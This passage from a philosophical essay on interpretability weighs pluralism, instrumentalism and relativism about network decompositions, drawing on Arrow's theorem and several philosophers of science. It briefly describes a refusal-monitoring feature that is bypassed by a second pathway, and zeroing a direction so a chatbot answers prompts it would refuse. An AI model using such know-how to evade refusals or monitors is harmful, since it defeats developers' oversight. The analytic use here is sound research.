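Requiring an explanation to match the network layer by layer doesn't single one out either, since a printout of all the network's arithmetic matches perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that such an explanation always exists, but dismiss it as too long to be illuminating. They also accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts and purposes of the person who wants it. Someone who needs a safety guarantee, for example, wants more detail than someone who needs a rough way to steer the network. Their view is therefore best understood as allowing many good descriptions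 of the same thing.

Van Fraassen's reply to Putnam applies here almost word for word. He said that theories compete and only the successful ones survive, so their success should surprise nobody. Training selects SAEs too, and their makers usually select again when deciding which to publish. But selection explains only why the survivors did well at what people selected them for, not why any of them should do well at something else.

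### Is there anything to extract?

According to the strong feature hypothesis, everything a network computes with is a direction, and each direction has one meaning that people can understand. The claim that networks contain explanations would be easiest to defend if this were true, because a big enough catalogue of directions would then be a complete account of the network. The weak version is only that networks represent some things as directions, and the evidence for it is good. Finding many such directions does little to establish the strong version, because the network may represent other things differently.

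There are two reasons to doubt the strong version. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a network might have one too. The counter would play a clear role in the computation without standing for anything in the text, so reading the texts on which it fires wouldn't help us understand it. Concepts also don't come in obvious units. It isn't clear whether a model should have one feature for dogs, one for each breed, or both.

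Explaining a skill by pointing to a feature may also just replace one question with another. If a model recognises Arabic by means of an Arabic feature, we still have to explain how that feature comes to fire on Arabic. It might simply check for Arabic letters or it might be sensitive to grammar, which are very different mechanisms. Eventually the explanation has to end in a mechanism that contains no further feature for what it does.

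Some knowledge may have no explicit form. A chess program might choose a move because it searched thousands of continuations and that move did best on average. In a sense, the program knows the move is better, but no part of it stores the reason. A system can therefore act on reasons that nobody could find by listing its parts, though this example doesn't show that language models work this way.

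Ayonrinde and Jaburi can accept much of this. They say they aren't committed to features being directions, and they allow that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on a bag of faulty heuristics. But they describe the ur-explanation as computations over representations, so where a skill has no representation behind it, there is less to extract than they hope. Dennett's view handles such skills better. The chess player built from gliders really does prefer good moves, and a person who knows this can predict its play, even if no group of cells stores the preference. A pluralist can be a realist about such a pattern without expecting to find it in a dictionary of features.

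### Interventions that nobody fitted

The most obvious test a pluralist could use to separate the two views is an intervention that played no part in training or choosing the decomposition. As argued earlier, an account of something that later layers use should pass such tests, while a map that memorised its training sentences, as Sutter and colleagues' map for names seems to have done, should fail them.

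The instrumentalist can reply that he also expects good tools to keep working. The agnostic's view already includes this expectation, since a theory that is right about everything observable is right about tomorrow's experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Gideon Rosen noted that present evidence doesn't favour either the belief that a theory is right about everything observable at any time or the belief that it is right about everything observed so far. Everyone who plans to use a tool tomorrow goes beyond the evidence. So a successful new test doesn't count for the pluralist against the instrumentalist, because they both predicted it.

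The reply is less convincing when someone asks which new cases are similar enough to the old ones. A track record on one set of names doesn't settle whether other names, other languages or longer sentences are similar enough. Answering in advance requires a claim about the network, such as "this works wherever later layers read the giver's position from this direction". The plain instrumentalist can refuse to make such a claim and test each new kind of case from scratch. That is consistent but laborious, and people who use SAEs rarely stick to it. The agnostic can make the claim and call it a working assumption.

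### Independent methods that agree

Hacking imagined a machine that makes the same grid at smaller and smaller sizes until it is too small to see with the naked eye. Under a microscope, the tiny grid has the right shape, and other microscopes that rely on unrelated physical processes show the same shape. Hacking thought it would be absurd to call this a coincidence. Van Fraassen replied that the argument assumes persistent agreement must have a true explanation, which is what he denies.

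That answer is weaker for networks because we can inspect their internals directly. If an SAE and a method that doesn't use one find the same refusal direction, researchers can check whether activations on refused and answered prompts separate along it, and whether later layers respond to it.

A better reply for the instrumentalist is that methods may agree because their builders wanted the same things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this point about SAEs. Anyone who trains an SAE assumes that features are sparse and linear, and anyone who chooses a TopK or JumpReLU design also assumes that features are seldom both weak and important. Shared assumptions like these can produce agreement by themselves, as in Wimsatt's example of the group selection models.

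A pluralist also can't easily demand agreement, since she expects some legitimate decompositions to differ. She can still use agreement to support what they share, such as the subspaces that recur across seeds. Culcu suggests that if networks discover real patterns, different architectures should converge. A pluralist about one network needn't expect this, since two networks could solve a task in different ways and each could have correct descriptions.

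### Failures with a cause in the network

Suppose a company detects refusals by monitoring a "refusal" feature that activates whenever its chatbot refuses a request. Researchers then remove the feature and find that the chatbot still refuses, because a second pathway also produces refusals. The feature is just as useful for detecting refusals as before, but the claim that refusals depend on it is false.

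The decomposition in this case is useful for its task but mistaken about the network, which is a problem for the plain instrumentalist. If a decomposition makes no claim about the network, facts about the network can show that it is unsuited to some task, but not that it is mistaken.

The instrumentalist's best reply is that a tool's faults have causes too. A knife may cut badly because of tiny chips in the steel, and nobody concludes that knives are true or false. Tracing the chatbot's behaviour to a second pathway commits him only to facts about weights and activations, which he never doubted. But unlike a knife, the researchers' account made a prediction about refusals, and the second pathway refuted it. The agnostic can accept the refutation because he always thought the account was either true or false.

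Tracing a feature account's failures can also help decide between strong and mild realism. On the strong view, which Dennett attributes to Jerry Fodor, noise partly hides a perfect underlying pattern. Dennett himself thinks an orderly pattern can be the combined effect of countless small causes, with no clean process underneath. When a feature account fails, researchers can look for a neat mechanism that something else has interfered with. If they keep finding only a tendency that mostly holds, Dennett's view fits the network better.

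### Which kinds of pluralism remain distinct

A pluralist who accepts a decomposition only because it suits someone's purpose is an instrumentalist. Williams and colleagues risk instrumentalism when they judge decompositions by their usefulness in different research contexts, although their emphasis on causal understanding makes their view less instrumentalist.

A pluralist faces the same problem if she accepts accounts that contradict each other about the same step. On one account of the pairs task, the network compares the right-hand pair, and on another it never does. Both may predict the answers, and an instrumentalist can keep both. To keep both, the pluralist has to either show that they describe different things, for example because the network works out the answer twice, or stop claiming that they describe the network.

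Accepting two dictionaries that cover one circle with different arrows is only pluralism about notation, which a monist can accept as well.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are clearly not instrumentalists. They are hardly pluralists either, because although they allow many good explanations, they think all of them approximate the same thing.

Pluralism about levels of detail holds up better. Experiments could refute the claims based on either the small dictionary or the large one, just as Jones and Brown could lose their bets, so this view is distinct from plain instrumentalism. It is harder to say how much it differs from agnosticism. An agnostic about physics can withhold belief about whatever lies behind the observations. But an agnostic who accepts that an account of a network is right about every state and every intervention can only doubt whether its parts are the network's natural units, and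 a pluralist of Dennett's kind doesn't say that they are.

Pluralism and instrumentalism would separate most clearly in the case imagined earlier, where an attention head and an MLP block read the same region along different directions. An instrumentalist could use both sets of directions but couldn't explain why both are needed without describing the network. Whether trained models contain such a case is an empirical question.

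## Do the constraints separate pluralism from relativism?

Even if a pluralist shows that her decomposition describes the network and isn't only a useful tool, a relativist can point out that people chose the four criteria, the pass marks and the weight given to each criterion. Other people might have chosen differently and accepted different decompositions, and it isn't obvious that either group would have made a mistake.

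### Two reasons for having several decompositions

Sometimes more than one decomposition passes even when everyone uses the same standards. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the standards and the evidence together don't determine a single answer. For example, Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in a toy network, and anyone who accepts their test has to agree that all 85 pass it.

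In other cases, people apply different standards to the same network. One researcher wants to read every active feature, so she rejects any dictionary with an L0 above 20. Another cares most about preserving the model's output, so he rejects her dictionary and keeps one with an L0 of 500. This is relativity of standards, and it turns into relativism if nothing makes either set of standards better. Kusch (2016), in *Epistemic relativism, scepticism, pluralism*, says that all forms of epistemic relativism (relativism about knowledge and justification) claim that nobody can neutrally show one set of standards to be superior to the others.

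To tell the two situations apart, we can ask the researchers to agree on one list of standards. The plurality doesn't depend on the researchers having different standards if both dictionaries pass, but it does if every list they try admits only one dictionary.

Neither pluralism nor relativism entails the other. A pluralist who relies on underdetermination can think that there is one right set of standards and that several decompositions meet it. Conversely, as Veigl argues in *Notes on a complicated relationship*, a relativist can hold that, by her own standards, only one account should stand. A pluralist risks relativism when she admits a decomposition because somebody's standards favour it. Williams and colleagues seem to do this when they argue from researchers' different goals.

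### Three decompositions with no winner

Even people who agree on the criteria can disagree about how much each one should count. The scores in this table are invented.

| Decomposition | Fidelity | Intervention success | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Q | 85% | 80% | 50% |
| R | 80% | 70% | 80% |

Suppose we compare decompositions two at a time and prefer the one that does better on most criteria. P beats Q on fidelity and stability, Q beats R on fidelity and intervention success, and R beats P on intervention success and stability. These preferences form a cycle, so they don't rank the three decompositions.

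A knockout contest would produce a winner, but whoever set the order of the matches would choose it, because the decomposition that enters last always wins. If P meets Q first, P wins and then loses to R. If Q meets R first, Q wins and then loses to P. If R meets P first, R wins and then loses to Q.

### Too many rules, or none

Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applies this old puzzle about elections to science. He treats each criterion for a good theory as a voter that ranks the competing theories. A method for choosing theories is then a rule that combines these rankings into one.

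The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no such rule can meet four modest conditions when there are three or more options. For decompositions, the conditions would be these:

- The rule gives an overall ranking whatever the individual rankings are (unrestricted domain).
- If one decomposition beats another on every criterion, the rule ranks it higher (weak Pareto).
- The order of two decompositions depends only on how the criteria order those two, and a third decomposition makes no difference (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
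- No criterion gets its way every time it prefers one decomposition to another (non-dictatorship).

Majority voting meets the other three conditions but fails the first, because it produces no ranking from the invented scores. Arrow proved that every other rule also fails at least one of the four conditions.

Kuhn said that there is no neutral algorithm for choosing between theories. Okasha points out that Kuhn meant there are too many reasonable algorithms, because scientists can weight accuracy and simplicity in many reasonable ways and nothing singles out one of them. Arrow's theorem suggests the opposite problem, that there is no reasonable way to combine the criteria.

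Kuhn's problem fits relativism, because two groups can weight the criteria differently and each be right by its own weights. Arrow's problem is as serious for a relativist as for anyone else. She holds that a group's standards justify its verdicts, but if no acceptable rule combines those standards, the group has no overall verdict to justify.

### Ways round the theorem

A single criterion could decide the choice, with the others used only to break ties. Okasha considers this for empiricists, who might always put fit with the data first. His main objection is that real data contain noise, so the theory that fits them best often fits the noise. Activations contain no measurement noise, but always putting fidelity first would be worse for networks, because a complete set of random directions would rank above every SAE that leaves anything out.

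Okasha prefers a solution from the economist Amartya Sen. Arrow's rules use only the order of the options, so they ignore whether P beats Q narrowly or by a wide margin. Sen allowed the rule to use scores, which makes acceptable rules possible as long as scores on different criteria are comparable to some extent. One such rule comes from Bayesian statistics, which multiplies how plausible a theory was beforehand by how probable the theory makes the evidence. Both numbers are probabilities.

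Multiplying works for the invented example as well. P scores 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378, Q scores 0.34 and R scores 0.448, so R ranks first. The three criteria don't need a common unit, because doubling every stability score would double all three products without changing their order. But each criterion does need a real zero, and fidelity has more than one candidate. Explained variance gives a score of zero to a method that always returns the average activation. Suppose a dictionary of random directions explains 75% of the variance in this network, and we score that dictionary as zero instead, so that fidelity measures how much of the remaining 25% a decomposition explains. The fidelity scores become 60%, 40% and 20%. P now ranks first with 0.252, Q gets 0.16, and R comes last with 0.112. The ranking has changed even though the network, the decompositions and their order on each criterion are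 the same.

Okasha concludes that escaping Arrow's problem this way brings back Kuhn's, since many rules then become acceptable. Bayesians have arguments that their rule is the right one, but nobody has a comparable argument for a particular way of combining fidelity, intervention success and stability.

Other philosophers deny that the theorem threatens science. Morreau (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, rejects the condition of unrestricted domain. A voter could have preferred a different candidate, but some facts about theories, such as which of two is simpler, could not have been different, so a rule needn't handle rankings that can never occur. Some facts about decompositions are fixed in the same way. A dictionary of 16,000 directions couldn't have been larger than one of 32,000, although their explained variance would differ on another network.

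Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepts this criticism but says it doesn't remove the threat, because Arrow's result also holds for many restricted sets of rankings. He leaves open whether it holds when one criterion is fixed in this way and another can vary, but reports a partial answer by the economist John Weymark for two criteria without ties. Acceptable rules exist in that case, but among any three theories, one criterion alone determines the order of at least one pair.

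Marcoci and Nguyen (2017), in *Objectivity, Ambiguity, and Theory Choice*, argue that the threat disappears if we take seriously the subjective elements that Kuhn saw in theory choice. That may save the rationality of science, but it concedes most of the relativist's position. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes avoiding the result by using shared verdicts, which for decompositions might be "good", "fair" and "poor". Someone would then have to decide whether 85% explained variance is good or only fair.

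A pluralist doesn't need to rank decompositions, only to decide which are admissible, so she can simply set a pass mark for each criterion. But the result then depends on the pass marks, as it did before on the weights. With marks of 80% for fidelity, 60% for intervention success and 50% for stability, all three invented decompositions pass. Raising the intervention mark to 70% removes P, while marks of 85%, 60% and 60% leave only P. Her choice of marks can therefore determine whether she is a pluralist or a monist about the same network.

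### A checklist of virtues

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) sought a firmer basis for such choices. One of their starting points is a case in which two groups of researchers explained how the same model did an algorithmic task. Both explanations appeared valid, but they described inconsistent mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that without agreed criteria, researchers can only suspend judgement or rely on personal preference.

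Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework has two stages. To count at all, an explanation must be about the model itself, refer to real entities inside it, give a step-by-step causal account and make predictions that could turn out false. The second stage compares the explanations that meet these four conditions by their "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They collect about a dozen virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science and mark three as the most important. These are simplicity, fruitfulness (success on data that nobody had when they devised the explanation) and being hard to vary (small changes to the explanation would make it worse).

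They also give most of the virtues mathematical definitions. For example, an explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

log (probability of the data according to E) − (complexity of E).

This formula puts accuracy and simplicity on a single scale, which makes them more comparable than Sen's solution requires. Suppose one explanation gives the data a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and takes 40 bits to write down. In base-2 logarithms, it scores −100 − 40 = −140. Its rival gives the data a probability of 2⁻⁸⁰ but takes 70 bits, so it scores −150. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the formula to test for changes that would improve an explanation. They don't propose using it to rank rivals, but it could be used that way.

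The result would still depend on the reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation's length relative to background theory, so an explanation can be shorter for a reader who already knows the relevant mathematics. If that knowledge saves 20 bits on the second explanation and none on the first, the second scores −130 and is preferred. They also list three measures of simplicity (the number of entities, the length of the description and the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation) and note that these can rank explanations differently.

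The framework has no rule for combining the virtues. Its main table grades four methods, including SAEs and circuit analysis, as handling each virtue well, moderately or poorly, without adding up the grades. When virtues conflict, Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend explanations on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. P, Q and R are all on it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that researchers with different goals can trade the virtues off differently, and that choosing the right explanation is a value-laden task.

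The framework narrows the weighting problem but doesn't remove it. The validity conditions exclude some explanations before anyone weighs the virtues, and weak Pareto excludes any explanation that a rival beats on every virtue. The claim that the virtues point towards truth is the most promising answer to a relativist, because it gives a reason for having them other than preference. But the weights depend on how strongly each virtue points towards truth, and we may not know that even if we know that it does.

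### Longino's and Chang's standards

Helen Longino suggests six values for choosing between theories, which she presents as feminist alternatives to the usual ones. She values novelty rather than consistency with accepted theory, and ontological heterogeneity rather than the simplicity on Kuhn's list. Ontological heterogeneity favours theories that recognise many different kinds of thing. She also values attention to complex interactions, usefulness for human needs and the spreading of power. The only value she shares with Kuhn is empirical adequacy, which means that a theory's claims about observations agree with the data.

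Applied to networks, these values would lead to some different judgments. Someone who values simplicity might reject a dictionary that mixes single directions, curved surfaces and mechanisms spread over several layers, while someone who values heterogeneity might see the mixture as a reason to trust it.

Pluralists often appeal to values like these to distinguish themselves from relativists, and Veigl argues that this fails. Someone who wants to rid science of sexist theories will choose values that serve that end, and a realist will choose values that lead towards truth. But each choice of values depends on a broader idea of what good science is, and that idea depends in turn on the values chosen. Any justification of the choice is therefore circular, which leads back to relativism about which values to choose.

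Hasok Chang calls an organised set of scientific activities, with its own aims and standards of success and truth, a system of practice. In *Pluralism, Truth and Synthesis*, Ross (2025) compares Chang's account with Longino's in *The Fate of Knowledge*, where communities have their own interests and values. Both philosophers need to explain when two approaches merely differ and when they conflict, because if approaches never conflicted, all of them would have equal standing. Both also add more general standards for judging whether a whole community or system is healthy or beneficial.

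Ross argues that the general standards can't separate pluralism from relativism, because each community interprets them according to its own values. Suppose researchers who train SAEs and researchers who decompose weights both accept that a good approach must "help people understand models". The SAE researchers take this to mean giving features short descriptions that people can read, while the weight researchers take it to mean accounting for what the weights do on every input. Each group meets the standard as it interprets it, and an outsider who tried to decide between the interpretations would bring her own values to the decision.

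This is a good objection to the view that a general standard settles disputes by itself, but it may also apply to Ross's own alternative. Ross holds that scientists should strive for a single truth, helped by the friction between approaches, and communities presumably interpret "truth" through their own values too. A standard that needs interpreting can also still rule things out. The two groups disagree about what understanding requires, but neither would accept a dictionary whose descriptions wrongly predicted when its features fire.

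Ross's advice about conflict is useful whether or not the argument about relativism succeeds. Ross concludes from a study of evolutionary biology between about 1920 and 1950 that scientists treat different approaches as conflicting until someone shows that they don't conflict. An interpretability researcher who followed this advice would look for an input or an intervention on which two inconsistent accounts of a model disagree before calling both valid, even if each had passed its own tests.

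### True whoever asks

The pluralist's best reply to the relativist is to claim that a decomposition meets a certain standard for a certain aim, rather than that it is correct. For example, she might say that setting a particular direction to zero at layer 12 makes a chatbot answer at least 90 of 100 listed prompts that it would otherwise refuse. A regulator, the chatbot's developer and a relativist can all run this experiment, and they will get the same result.

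Asking whether a decomposition meets a given standard is like asking whether a suitcase meets an airline's size limit. Airlines set different limits, and none is the true one, but anyone can measure the suitcase to check whether it meets a particular limit, and a passenger can be wrong about the answer whichever airline he prefers.

The reply allows people to be mistaken by their own standards, and shows that facts about the network determine when they are. It also makes standards open to criticism, because whether a standard serves an aim is a question of fact. If an astronomer who wants to repair a model's brightness estimates picks SAEs by reconstruction quality, Kendiukhov's results suggest that she has picked a poor standard for her purpose. She can discover this without adopting anyone else's values. Many disputes between interpretability researchers may be of this kind, since people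 who want the same thing often disagree about which scores predict it.

The pluralist also concedes a lot in this reply. Veigl, adapting a definition by Kusch, distinguishes some versions of relativism. On one version, the truth of a claim that a belief is justified depends on who is assessing the claim. The reply rules this out for claims that state their standard. On another version, being justified is a real relation between a belief and other things, including a set of standards. A relativist of this sort already thinks that claims of justification implicitly refer to standards, so she can welcome the pluralist's rewritten claims as a clearer statement of her own view. She would add that nobody has given a neutral reason for preferring the regulator's aim to the company's, and the pluralist doesn't try to give one in this reply.

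It also covers only standards precise enough to test, such as "the model is at least 90% accurate on these swaps," which is true or false regardless of who asks. The claim "these features are interpretable" isn't true or false until someone says who has to interpret them and how well, and different communities will answer those questions differently, as Ross says.

### Is there a minimum for every aim?

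The relativist's remaining claim would be less interesting if some standard applied whatever a person's aim was. Weak Pareto is a candidate, but it applies only to people who share the criteria. If a fourth invented decomposition, S, scored 75%, 55% and 45%, P would beat it on all three criteria. Okasha notes that no rational scientist could use a rule that ranked the loser higher in such a case. But this shows only that S is worse than P. A small dictionary may score lower than a large one on every criterion and still be right about the features it lists.

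Empirical adequacy applies more widely. Anyone who says what a part of a network does makes a claim that an experiment can refute. A designer who only wants a striking picture for a press release can ignore this constraint because he isn't claiming anything about the network. A relativist can correctly point out that caring about correctness is itself a standard, but it is hard to see how anyone could reject that standard while still offering a decomposition as an account of a network.

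But this minimum excludes only false claims, and the claim that a set of random directions adds up to each activation is true. To exclude that decomposition, we have to require more than truth, such as a short description or a useful intervention, and people with unusual aims may not want either.

Comparison with a random control does better here, because it works with whatever aim a person has. Suppose someone recommends a dictionary for detecting the sentiment of reviews, but random directions detect it equally well. Then the dictionary's directions aren't what makes the method work, and the recommendation is mistaken by the person's own standards. The same reasoning applies to any other aim for which success can be measured, though the result may differ between aims. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on layer 12 of Gemma, for example, the SAE with random directions came close to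 the trained one at probing but not at editing facts.

Nearly everyone who recommends a decomposition is therefore bound by the rule that it must beat random parts at the job they recommend it for. This rule excludes a random dictionary without assuming that everyone cares about sparsity or stability. But P, Q and R could all meet it, and the choice between them would still depend on what one wanted them for.
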